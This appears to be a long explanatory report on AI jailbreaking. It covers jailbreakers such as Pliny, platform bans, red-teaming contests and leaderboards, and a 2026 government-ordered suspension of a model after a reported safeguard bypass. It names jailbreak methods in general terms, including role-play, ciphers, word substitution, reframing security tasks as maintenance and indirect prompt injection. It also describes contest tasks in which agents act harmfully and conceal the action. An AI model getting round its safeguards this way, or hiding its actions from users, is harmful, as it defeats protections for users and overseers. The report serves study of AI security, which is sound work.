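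BT6, a smaller group that Pliny leads, says on its website that Pliny has broken "every frontier model within hours of release". Nobody can confirm this from a feed that shows only successes. Pliny has continued to claim new jailbreaks, including one of Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

### BT6 and work for AI companies

BT6 is more like a consultancy than a fan club. In December 2025, Latent Space described it as a collective of 28 "operators" who had joined in two cohorts after being vetted for skill and integrity. BT6's undated website lists 27 active operators, and one departure would explain the difference. The group also claims more than 160 years of combined experience, over 30 conference talks and more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities.

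The vulnerability count works out at about 150 per operator. BT6 does not say what it counts as a vulnerability or who received the reports. It also advertises penetration testing (breaking into ordinary computer systems with the owner's permission) and describes some members as bug bounty veterans, so many of the 4,000 may be conventional software flaws rather than jailbreaks.

BT6 says it has worked with several leading AI labs and with companies whose products reach more than a billion people, but it names none of them. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that they did contract work, "including some red teaming", but did not name a client. Pliny said AI companies had been in touch and were "quite impressed". As far as Pliny could remember, no government agency had tried to buy a jailbreak. Neither Pliny nor BT6 mentioned a permanent job at a lab. Some paid work is likely, but the customers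 and terms remain unclear.

BT6 publicly insists on openness, and Latent Space summarised its position as refusing to take part in work if it cannot release the data. For that reason, Pliny stayed out of an Anthropic challenge with a $30,000 bounty, and the two guests said they had also turned down corporate work. Yet BT6's website offers prospective clients "total discretion". A group could do both by publishing general techniques and keeping clients' details private, but a company paying for tests would often want the techniques kept private too. Pliny also withheld one jailbreak in July 2026.

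Some companies may have been paying for this skill while forbidding ordinary users to use it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists "attempts to circumvent our safeguards" among the uses the company may prohibit. OpenAI looks for violations with automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. According to its help page on deactivated accounts, the company warns users about certain violations and may close their accounts if they ignore the warnings.

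Pliny's experience up to 2024 fitted the milder end of that policy. Pliny reported a "fair share of warnings" but no ban from any provider, and believed most companies regarded public jailbreaking as a service to them. Providers also have a practical reason for restraint, because Pliny posts exploits where they can read them and a ban would not remove the posts.

An unknown user who tries the same prompts may fare worse. Automated tools may flag both users for the same text, but the unknown user has no comparable public record to show the company what they were trying to do. Pliny's continued access is therefore weak evidence that companies tolerate jailbreaking in general.

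### Reddit's ban and X's terms

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the forums from which Shen and colleagues had collected prompts two years earlier. The subreddit had more than 229,000 users, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb, which reported the ban within hours. Users said they had received no warning.

Reddit's notice on the forum's old page cited Rule 8, which forbids interfering with the normal use of Reddit. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, a critical blog post, gives the same reason. The notice did not identify any offending posts, and Rule 8 does not clearly cover a forum whose members were mostly trying to disrupt another company's product. Some users guessed, without offering evidence, that Reddit was protecting its agreements to supply data to companies such as OpenAI. Reddit may have been reacting to conduct that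 outsiders could not see.

There is little good evidence of where the users went. PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling up with people from the banned forum and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls, but it gave no numbers and named no servers. Its reporter was writing on the day of the ban, and so could have seen the first arrivals but not where most people settled. BASI's figure of 40,000 members dates from the same month, but without a count from before the ban, it is impossible to tell how many of them came from Reddit. Many of the banned forum's 229,000 members may not have moved anywhere, since joining a Reddit forum takes one click and many members only read.

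RoboRhythms argued that the ban would drive experiments underground, where they would be harder to monitor. This is partly right, because anybody could read the Reddit forum, including AI companies looking for exploits to patch, and Discord conversations are harder to find with a search engine. But a server with 40,000 members is hardly secret, and a company can join it. Companies would lose more if the most skilled users moved to small private groups, as some had already done in 2023.

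The social network X, where Pliny has the largest known following, changed its terms in the same period. From 15 January 2026, the new terms forbade attempts to get around X's controls, "including through 'jailbreaking', 'prompt engineering or injection'", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. (Prompt injection usually means hiding instructions in material that a model will read.) The previous terms, from November 2024, had no such wording. PiunikaWeb credited Pliny with spotting the change and reported that X could close the accounts of people who broke the rule.

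X announced the revision in *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), which told users about "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" but did not use the word "jailbreaking". X also made users responsible for the prompts they enter and the outputs they obtain.

The clause covers attempts to bypass X's own controls, which would include those on Grok, the chatbot built into the site, but it does not ban talking about jailbreaks. On a plain reading, a user may still post a ChatGPT jailbreak on X, although posting a working Grok jailbreak comes close to admitting a breach of the terms. The clause forbids "prompt engineering", which is also the usual name for wording a request carefully, only when it is used to get around controls. X could try to interpret this wording more broadly. The reports by CryptoSlate and PiunikaWeb predate 15 January, so they describe the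 powers X gave itself but cannot show how it has used them.

PiunikaWeb saw that month's events as signs of a coordinated effort by the major platforms. It added that the code-sharing site GitHub was taking down repositories, but did not name any. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has produced evidence that the companies consulted one another, and each could have acted for its own reasons. Reddit closed a forum under an old rule, while X wrote a new one to protect its own services.

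X revised its terms again, effective 9 October 2026. Its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists changes to how X handles disputes and to users' responsibility for features that act on their behalf, but does not mention jailbreaking. The jailbreaking clause may well be unchanged, though X also left the word out of its summary when it first added the rule.

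## Jailbreaking contests and public leaderboards

AI companies were offering jailbreakers prize money while Reddit and X were restricting them. In a contest, everyone attempts the same tasks and the organizers record failures as well as successes, so the results can provide the attack success rates that launch-day jailbreak claims lack.

Contests rank attackers and reward whoever breaks the most targets or breaks them first. Model leaderboards rank AI systems by how well they resist a common set of attacks, which gives companies a reason to invest in safeguards. Jailbreak Chat used votes to rank the prompts themselves. A contest can also supply attacks for a leaderboard, since organisers may keep the successful ones and try them on later models.

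### HackAPrompt and DEF CON 31

HackAPrompt, an online contest held in 2023, drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest's ten challenges. In each, the organisers had instructed a model to do an ordinary job such as translation. Contestants added their own text to try to make the model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead.

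HackAPrompt's organisers chose a harmless phrase so that a program could check the result and nobody had to produce dangerous material. The contest therefore tested whether users could override a developer's instructions, which is a useful skill for jailbreaking, but not whether they could get forbidden information.

A successful prompt scored *d* × (100,000 − |*p*|), where *d* is the challenge's difficulty, from 1 to 10, and |*p*| is the prompt's length in tokens. The organisers doubled the score if the target was ChatGPT. Their worked example subtracts the length from 10,000 instead of 100,000, so it is unclear whether a 500-token prompt lost 0.5% or 5% of its points. Contestants did shorten their prompts as the deadline approached, while the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected from forums grew longer during the same year.

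The rules also affected which models people attacked. GPT-3 was the default in the practice area, but contestants tried only about 56,000 prompts on it. They tried about 277,000 on ChatGPT, which carried the bonus, and about 228,000 on FLAN-T5-XXL, which had its own $2,000 prize.

Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, although the organisers had thought their prompts robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis. In the practice area, 7.7% of about 560,000 prompts succeeded. Of the roughly 42,000 prompts that contestants submitted, 83.2% succeeded, because people had tested and refined them first. A contest's attack success rate can therefore vary tenfold depending on what the organisers count as an attempt.

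The contest's prizes totaled $37,500, and the winning team received $5,000 in cash and $7,000 in credits from sponsors. Schulhoff and colleagues published the prompts, so any company, researcher or attacker can use them.

In August 2023, the AI Village, a group at the hacker convention DEF CON, held the public Generative Red Team challenge at DEF CON 31 in Las Vegas, where visitors attacked chatbots in person. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the village's challenges among several human red-teaming efforts that have together produced millions of adversarial interactions. The convention's share may be small, since one later online contest on the list produced 1.8 million attempts.

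### Gray Swan's Arena

That contest took place on the Arena, a website that the Pittsburgh security company Gray Swan opened in September 2024. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the Arena's totals by December 2026 at 19 contests, 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, with more than $1 million paid in prizes.

In an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that contestants in the first contest often jailbroke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day. He said the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

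*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the contest that produced the 1.8 million attempts, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a database or an online shop. The contest covered 22 models in 44 simulated settings. In one, attackers tried to persuade a medical clerk's AI assistant to reveal another patient's records. Prizes totalling $171,800 rewarded the total number of successful attacks ("breaks"), speed, and being first to break a target. An AI judge marked each entry, and experts from the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the sponsors, could review appeals.

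Contestants broke the models more than 62,000 times, in about 3.4% of attempts, and every model failed repeatedly. Direct attacks, in which the contestant talked to the agent, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for indirect prompt injections, which were hidden in material the agent would read. Jailbreakers try to make a model break its maker's rules, while attackers who use indirect injections make it act against an innocent user, and a company can defend well against one threat and badly against the other.

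Much of the Arena's later work has concerned indirect injection. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan ran such contests in late 2025 and repeatedly in 2026. Dziemian and colleagues report that in the first, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep its final message from revealing the action. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

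Gray Swan hid the models' identities by giving each contestant a different set of false names for them, so contestants could not single out a model known to be weak. But contestants could see the whole conversation their text would go into, which real attackers rarely can. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

Gray Swan released far less of this material than HackAPrompt's organisers had. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The full set went to the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model.

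On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with IPI Black, another contest on indirect injection, which offered $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection paid for the prizes, and Gray Swan scheduled new scenarios each week until 2 November. A human has to direct every agent under test, according to Kahn, and Gray Swan excludes anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. Reflection calls IPI Black the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far, though Reflection is a sponsor and its own model was a target.

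The new Arena also offers beginners' challenges and training certificates. Gray Swan may invite the best performers to join paid testing projects, so a high rank can lead to work as well as prize money. Some of that work takes place in private arenas, where vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails.

Gray Swan's next public contest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November. Of its 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, at 11.4%. Gray Swan also reports that, across 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and 1,179 of them achieved at least one break.

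Gray Swan also uses the Arena's attacks to rank models. On its test of safeguards against chemical weapons requests, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they do not end up in training data.

### Anthropic's challenge of February 2025

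Anthropic ran its own contest from 3 to 10 February 2025 to test its new safety classifiers. In an earlier bounty programme, 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Willison (2025) was disappointed that only such a universal jailbreak counted, because a partial one would also have exposed a worrying gap.

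The public version had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. A contestant passed a level by getting a detailed answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the classifiers were running. The aim was to pass all eight with one jailbreak. An automated grader, also a Claude model, checked whether enough details in each answer matched those in an answer from a model without safeguards.

The contest had technical trouble almost at once. Kowatek's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, a repost of VentureBeat's launch report, describes an interface fault that let some people, including Pliny, advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. At that point, nobody had beaten the system by Anthropic's definition.

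Anthropic offered no prize money until 5 February, the third day of the contest, when it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. On 9 February, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that someone had passed every level but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). Someone found one before the contest closed.

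Four entrants passed all eight levels, all of them on the sixth or seventh day. In its *Constitutional Classifiers* post, Anthropic names them:

- Valen Tagliabue was first to pass every level and won the $10,000. He had also been one of HackAPrompt's winners.
- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, won the $20,000 for the universal jailbreak.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp found a jailbreak that Anthropic judged borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one.
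- Andres Aldana passed all the levels without a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal.

Anthropic also chose to pay Senft-Grupp and Aldana, which brought the total to $55,000. HackerOne, which helped run the contest, gives the same total in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, or roughly 11 hours per person. It also gives 339 as the number who passed the first level, so the count probably leaves out people who failed that level. The successful methods were broadly familiar and included role-play, ciphers and harmless substitutes for dangerous words.

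As Anthropic points out, a real attacker would have had a harder time for two reasons. Contestants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas somebody making a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated persistent attackers and retrained the classifiers. Still, one team found a universal jailbreak within a week, so the classifiers made such jailbreaks difficult but not impossible.

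Pliny has been the contest's best-known critic. Latent Space lists Pliny's complaints as interface bugs, grader failures, moving goalposts and Anthropic's refusal to make the data open. VentureBeat's report supports the complaint about bugs. Anthropic partly confirmed the one about the grader, which had refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. It also re-marked the entries of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

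The charge that Anthropic moved the goalposts is harder to judge. Anthropic introduced prizes midway, and its decision afterwards about which jailbreaks counted as universal determined who won $20,000. But a universal jailbreak had been the goal since the launch, and Anthropic ended up paying more than it had offered.

The dispute over data had kept Pliny out of the paid competition, and there is a good case for publishing the attacks collected in the contest. Hundreds of people took part and only four entries earned anything, while Anthropic gained a large collection of attacks it could use to improve a commercial product. If the attacks had been published, other developers could have tested their own safeguards against them, and outsiders could have checked Anthropic's grading. Anthropic instead published a summary of the most successful methods.

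The case against full publication is that some of these attacks had just obtained detailed answers about chemical weapons. HackAPrompt's organisers could publish everything more easily because their contestants had only made models print a harmless phrase. Gray Swan's later arrangement suggests a compromise, in which governments receive all the attacks and the public gets a small set that does not work on closed models. This would not have satisfied Pliny, who wanted all the data to be open, but Anthropic could have shared more than a summary without giving every reader a working jailbreak.

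### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Attackers in a contest choose where to spend their time, so two models may face quite different attacks. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, avoided this by running the same attacks on every model in its AI Security Leaderboard, which it launched on 29 July 2026.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke jailbreaks into 67 components, such as a persona or a way of encoding text. They took most of these from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and rewrote them because they expected companies to have patched the exact prompts in circulation. A program combined the components at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

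The researchers tested each jailbreak with requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, they began with eight requests per subject and dropped any jailbreak that failed on more than half of them. They tested the remaining jailbreaks on 24 new requests and finally on the full set of 72. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one subject. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which required answers to every question.

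A model's score is the average amount that an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend on random search before finding one universal jailbreak. The score depends on how much each candidate costs to test and how many of them work.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
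| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For cyber attacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit on the likely cost of finding a working jailbreak. It is based on FAR.AI's finding none in 1,000 attempts, which shows that working jailbreaks are rare among the candidates. A longer search that also failed would have raised the limit, so the figure reflects the size of the experiment as well as the strength of the models.

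FAR.AI tested the models under nearly identical conditions. It sent each jailbreak to every model in the same way, but it tested Gemini two weeks before the other three and capped its answers at a shorter length. It also screened the two winners, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a medium reasoning setting, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak and so should have put them at a disadvantage. These differences are too small to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

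Grading errors probably did not determine the order either. Timm and colleagues compared the automated grader with human judgements of 600 answers and found that it had missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. Both weak models therefore probably had more universal jailbreaks than the table shows. FAR.AI did not systematically check whether the dangerous answers were correct, and launch-day claims have the same gap.

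The more serious limitation is that FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks. It left out methods that adapt to a model's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale, although they can work especially well on the strongest models. This also excluded Pliny's "soft" jailbreaks. The results therefore show only that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted fixed attacks, which is necessary for security and which two competitors failed to do.

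Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute measures how hard models are to jailbreak by the expert time required rather than the money. His *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the time experts needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful material. The institute has broken every system it has tested.

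FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. On 9 November 2026 it published a separate test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model answered 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and up to 99.4% when they used one short, reusable jailbreak. A ranking based on direct requests would have made the model look extremely safe.

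A model that refused every request would come top of FAR.AI's ranking. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tries to correct for this in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used.

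### Skill, task lists and withheld attacks

Contest scores depend heavily on who enters. Dziemian and colleagues think a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced their results, and Tagliabue's success in two unrelated contests suggests that the best attackers are few. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. A falling success rate could therefore mean that models have improved or that fewer good attackers took part.

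The Arena's overall rate has barely moved. It was about 3.4% of attempts in the spring 2025 contest, 3.2% in late 2025 and 2.8% in the totals published with Hazard Hunt. Because the tasks, targets and contestants all changed over that time, the small decline is not a reliable measure of progress, and models may have improved considerably.

The timing of a model's entry can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 contest late, after contestants had refined their attacks on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

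Success rates per attempt also understate the danger from persistent attackers. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 0.5%, the best rate in the late 2025 contest, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and some targets are harder than others, but for an attacker who can keep trying, the rate should matter less than whether any attempt works.

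A short list of tasks limits what any score can show. Anthropic asked eight questions about one kind of weapon, and FAR.AI covered five subjects that companies guard especially carefully. FAR.AI reasons that a model with weak safeguards on those subjects is probably weak elsewhere too. Strong safeguards on them don't imply strong safeguards elsewhere, because a company's classifiers may cover only a few subjects.

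Contest and leaderboard scores may never include the best attacks. Someone who finds a strong jailbreak between contests has a financial reason to save it for the next one, and until then the model looks safer than it is. Prizes for the first break discourage contestants from waiting once a contest is open, but they also discourage them from sharing partial discoveries the way forum users did with DAN. It is hard to know how often people save exploits, since those who do have reason to keep quiet about it. Organisers withhold attacks too, and FAR.AI acknowledges that it deliberately held some back from its leaderboard.

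## The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June to July 2026

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way round some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but the US government treated it as a national security matter and ordered the company to stop foreigners using the model. Anthropic switched it off for everyone for almost three weeks. At the time, companies and governments had no rule for what counted as a successful jailbreak of a model in public use, whereas the organisers of jailbreaking contests set one beforehand.

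### The launch and Pliny's claim

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so the safeguards that kept those abilities from Fable 5's users were very important. In the month before the launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

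Classifiers checked Fable 5's conversations for hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable 5's answers). When a classifier fired, the system passed the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic said this fallback happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

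Within days Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a method in which several AI agents did the prompting. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and of what they said was the model's system prompt.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, but the classifiers run separately and kept working. The company also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It reviewed recent use of the model more widely and found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain dangerous material.

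Anthropic was using a narrow definition of a jailbreak. A model's trained refusals are also a safeguard, so Pliny may well have jailbroken Fable 5 in the ordinary sense without defeating its classifiers. Help Net Security does not list explosives or psychological manipulation among the subjects the classifiers cover, so answers on those subjects would not show whether the classifiers had failed. The answers on hacking and chemistry matter more, but the dispute over them is about which model wrote them. Opus 4.8 probably wrote the ones Anthropic said were not from Fable 5, since flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, though the company did not name it. Anthropic has the logs that could settle this, but it was also defending its own product. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless stated without qualification that someone had bypassed the restriction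 on cyberattacks.

### Amazon's report

The government acted after Amazon's researchers privately reported a different finding. They found that Fable 5, after refusing an openly worded security task, would do much of the same work if they presented it as ordinary maintenance. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, having put in at least $13 billion, and was one of the first companies to use Mythos through Glasswing.

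*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs how the finding reached the government. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

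According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House then had the National Security Agency (NSA) check Amazon's findings, and the agency concluded that a user could remove the guardrails. If that check came between Jassy's call and the order, it took about a day at most.

Pliny may have added to officials' alarm. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says officials were worried by reports from Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher", whom it does not name. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the warning had come from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which fits Amazon but not Pliny, an anonymous hacker on X. Anthropic also traces the order to Amazon's report.

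### The order of 12 June

Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled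 both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick seems to have expected this. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned him that night after realising that the order meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### What each side said

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), citing a copy of the letter, reported Lutnick's stated concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might get hold of the models. Sacks connected this to the jailbreak. According to his account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the jailbreak broke through the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's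 hacking abilities. Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused because he didn't think the problem was serious. A source close to Anthropic denied in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the launch. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, while an administration official complained that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Both statements can be true. Anthropic said publicly at the launch that it could not rule out jailbreaks, so approving the release would have meant accepting some risk of one.

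The jailbreak was probably not the government's only reason. The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, Albergotti reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, found that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered a measure that some officials already wanted. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a congressional hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). This may be consistent with the other accounts, because the call could have prompted the evaluation.

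Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had given the researchers nothing they couldn't have got from other models. The company repeated the work in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases of leading models if the government applied the same standard to every company.

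Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and co-author of the international standards for handling reported software flaws, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that tested whether its repairs worked.

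Moussouris judged this to be ordinary defensive work. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that Anthropic could not block the behaviour without making the model worse at all three tasks. Her scripts and Anthropic's "demonstration" may well be the same thing, because one way to test a fix is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works.

An attacker could use the same process. As Kahn pointed out in Fortune, a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. But he added that the technique, as Moussouris described it, had not unlocked Mythos's most powerful ability, finding several flaws and combining them into a complete attack without human help.

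About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore better evidence of what security professionals could already do with other models than of what the paper contained.

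Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is the strongest evidence that the reported answers gave an attacker little or no uplift. But the flaws were easy to find, and a test that Haiku 4.5 can pass cannot measure how much more Fable 5 could do. If the same approach worked on difficult code, where Fable 5 has an advantage over other models, it could be far more useful to an attacker. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but its published comparisons cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials seem to have been worried about the model's stronger underlying abilities. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

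### The safety margin

Anthropic called the jailbreak minor partly because of where it sets its classifiers. Requests about software security range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits. In between are ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders make. Anthropic wants to block the ambiguous and harmful requests, but a classifier set exactly at the boundary between these and the harmless ones would miss some. To make such misses less likely, Anthropic also deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

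Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past the boundary they reach:

| Type of jailbreak | What the user can get | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Answers within the safety margin, and sometimes to ambiguous requests | Very unlikely to be harmful within the margin |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Typically low to moderate severity, because it limits the attacker |
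| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | The most concerning |

A jailbreak that breaches only the margin produces an answer that Anthropic would have been willing to give if its classifier could separate harmless requests from harmful ones more precisely, while one that breaches the core produces the help that the safeguards are meant to block. A breach of the margin can still be a useful warning, because a method that gets a mild request past the classifier may also work for a more harmful one.

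Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. That classification is debatable for Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic itself uses finding vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, not one in the margin, and writing code that exploits a flaw is even closer to the harmful end. Anthropic's definition of "minor" is loose enough to include some ambiguous behaviour, and the company described the case as borderline. Its classification therefore depends largely on the finding that weaker models could do the same.

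A wide margin also gives people more jailbreaks to report. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass, so the researchers' work would have been normal use on those models. It counted as a jailbreak on Fable 5 because Fable 5 had first refused.

### The patch and its price

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June. Press accounts at the time said officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. Herrera and Nolan wrote that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, but Politico reported on 18 June that the two sides were working on a deal.

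Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, not to every variation on it.

Anthropic and a US official gave different accounts of how the government judged the fix. Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and required more. CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong overall but still wanted this gap closed. Only Anthropic and the unnamed official have reported CAISI's view, and both had an interest in how the negotiations looked.

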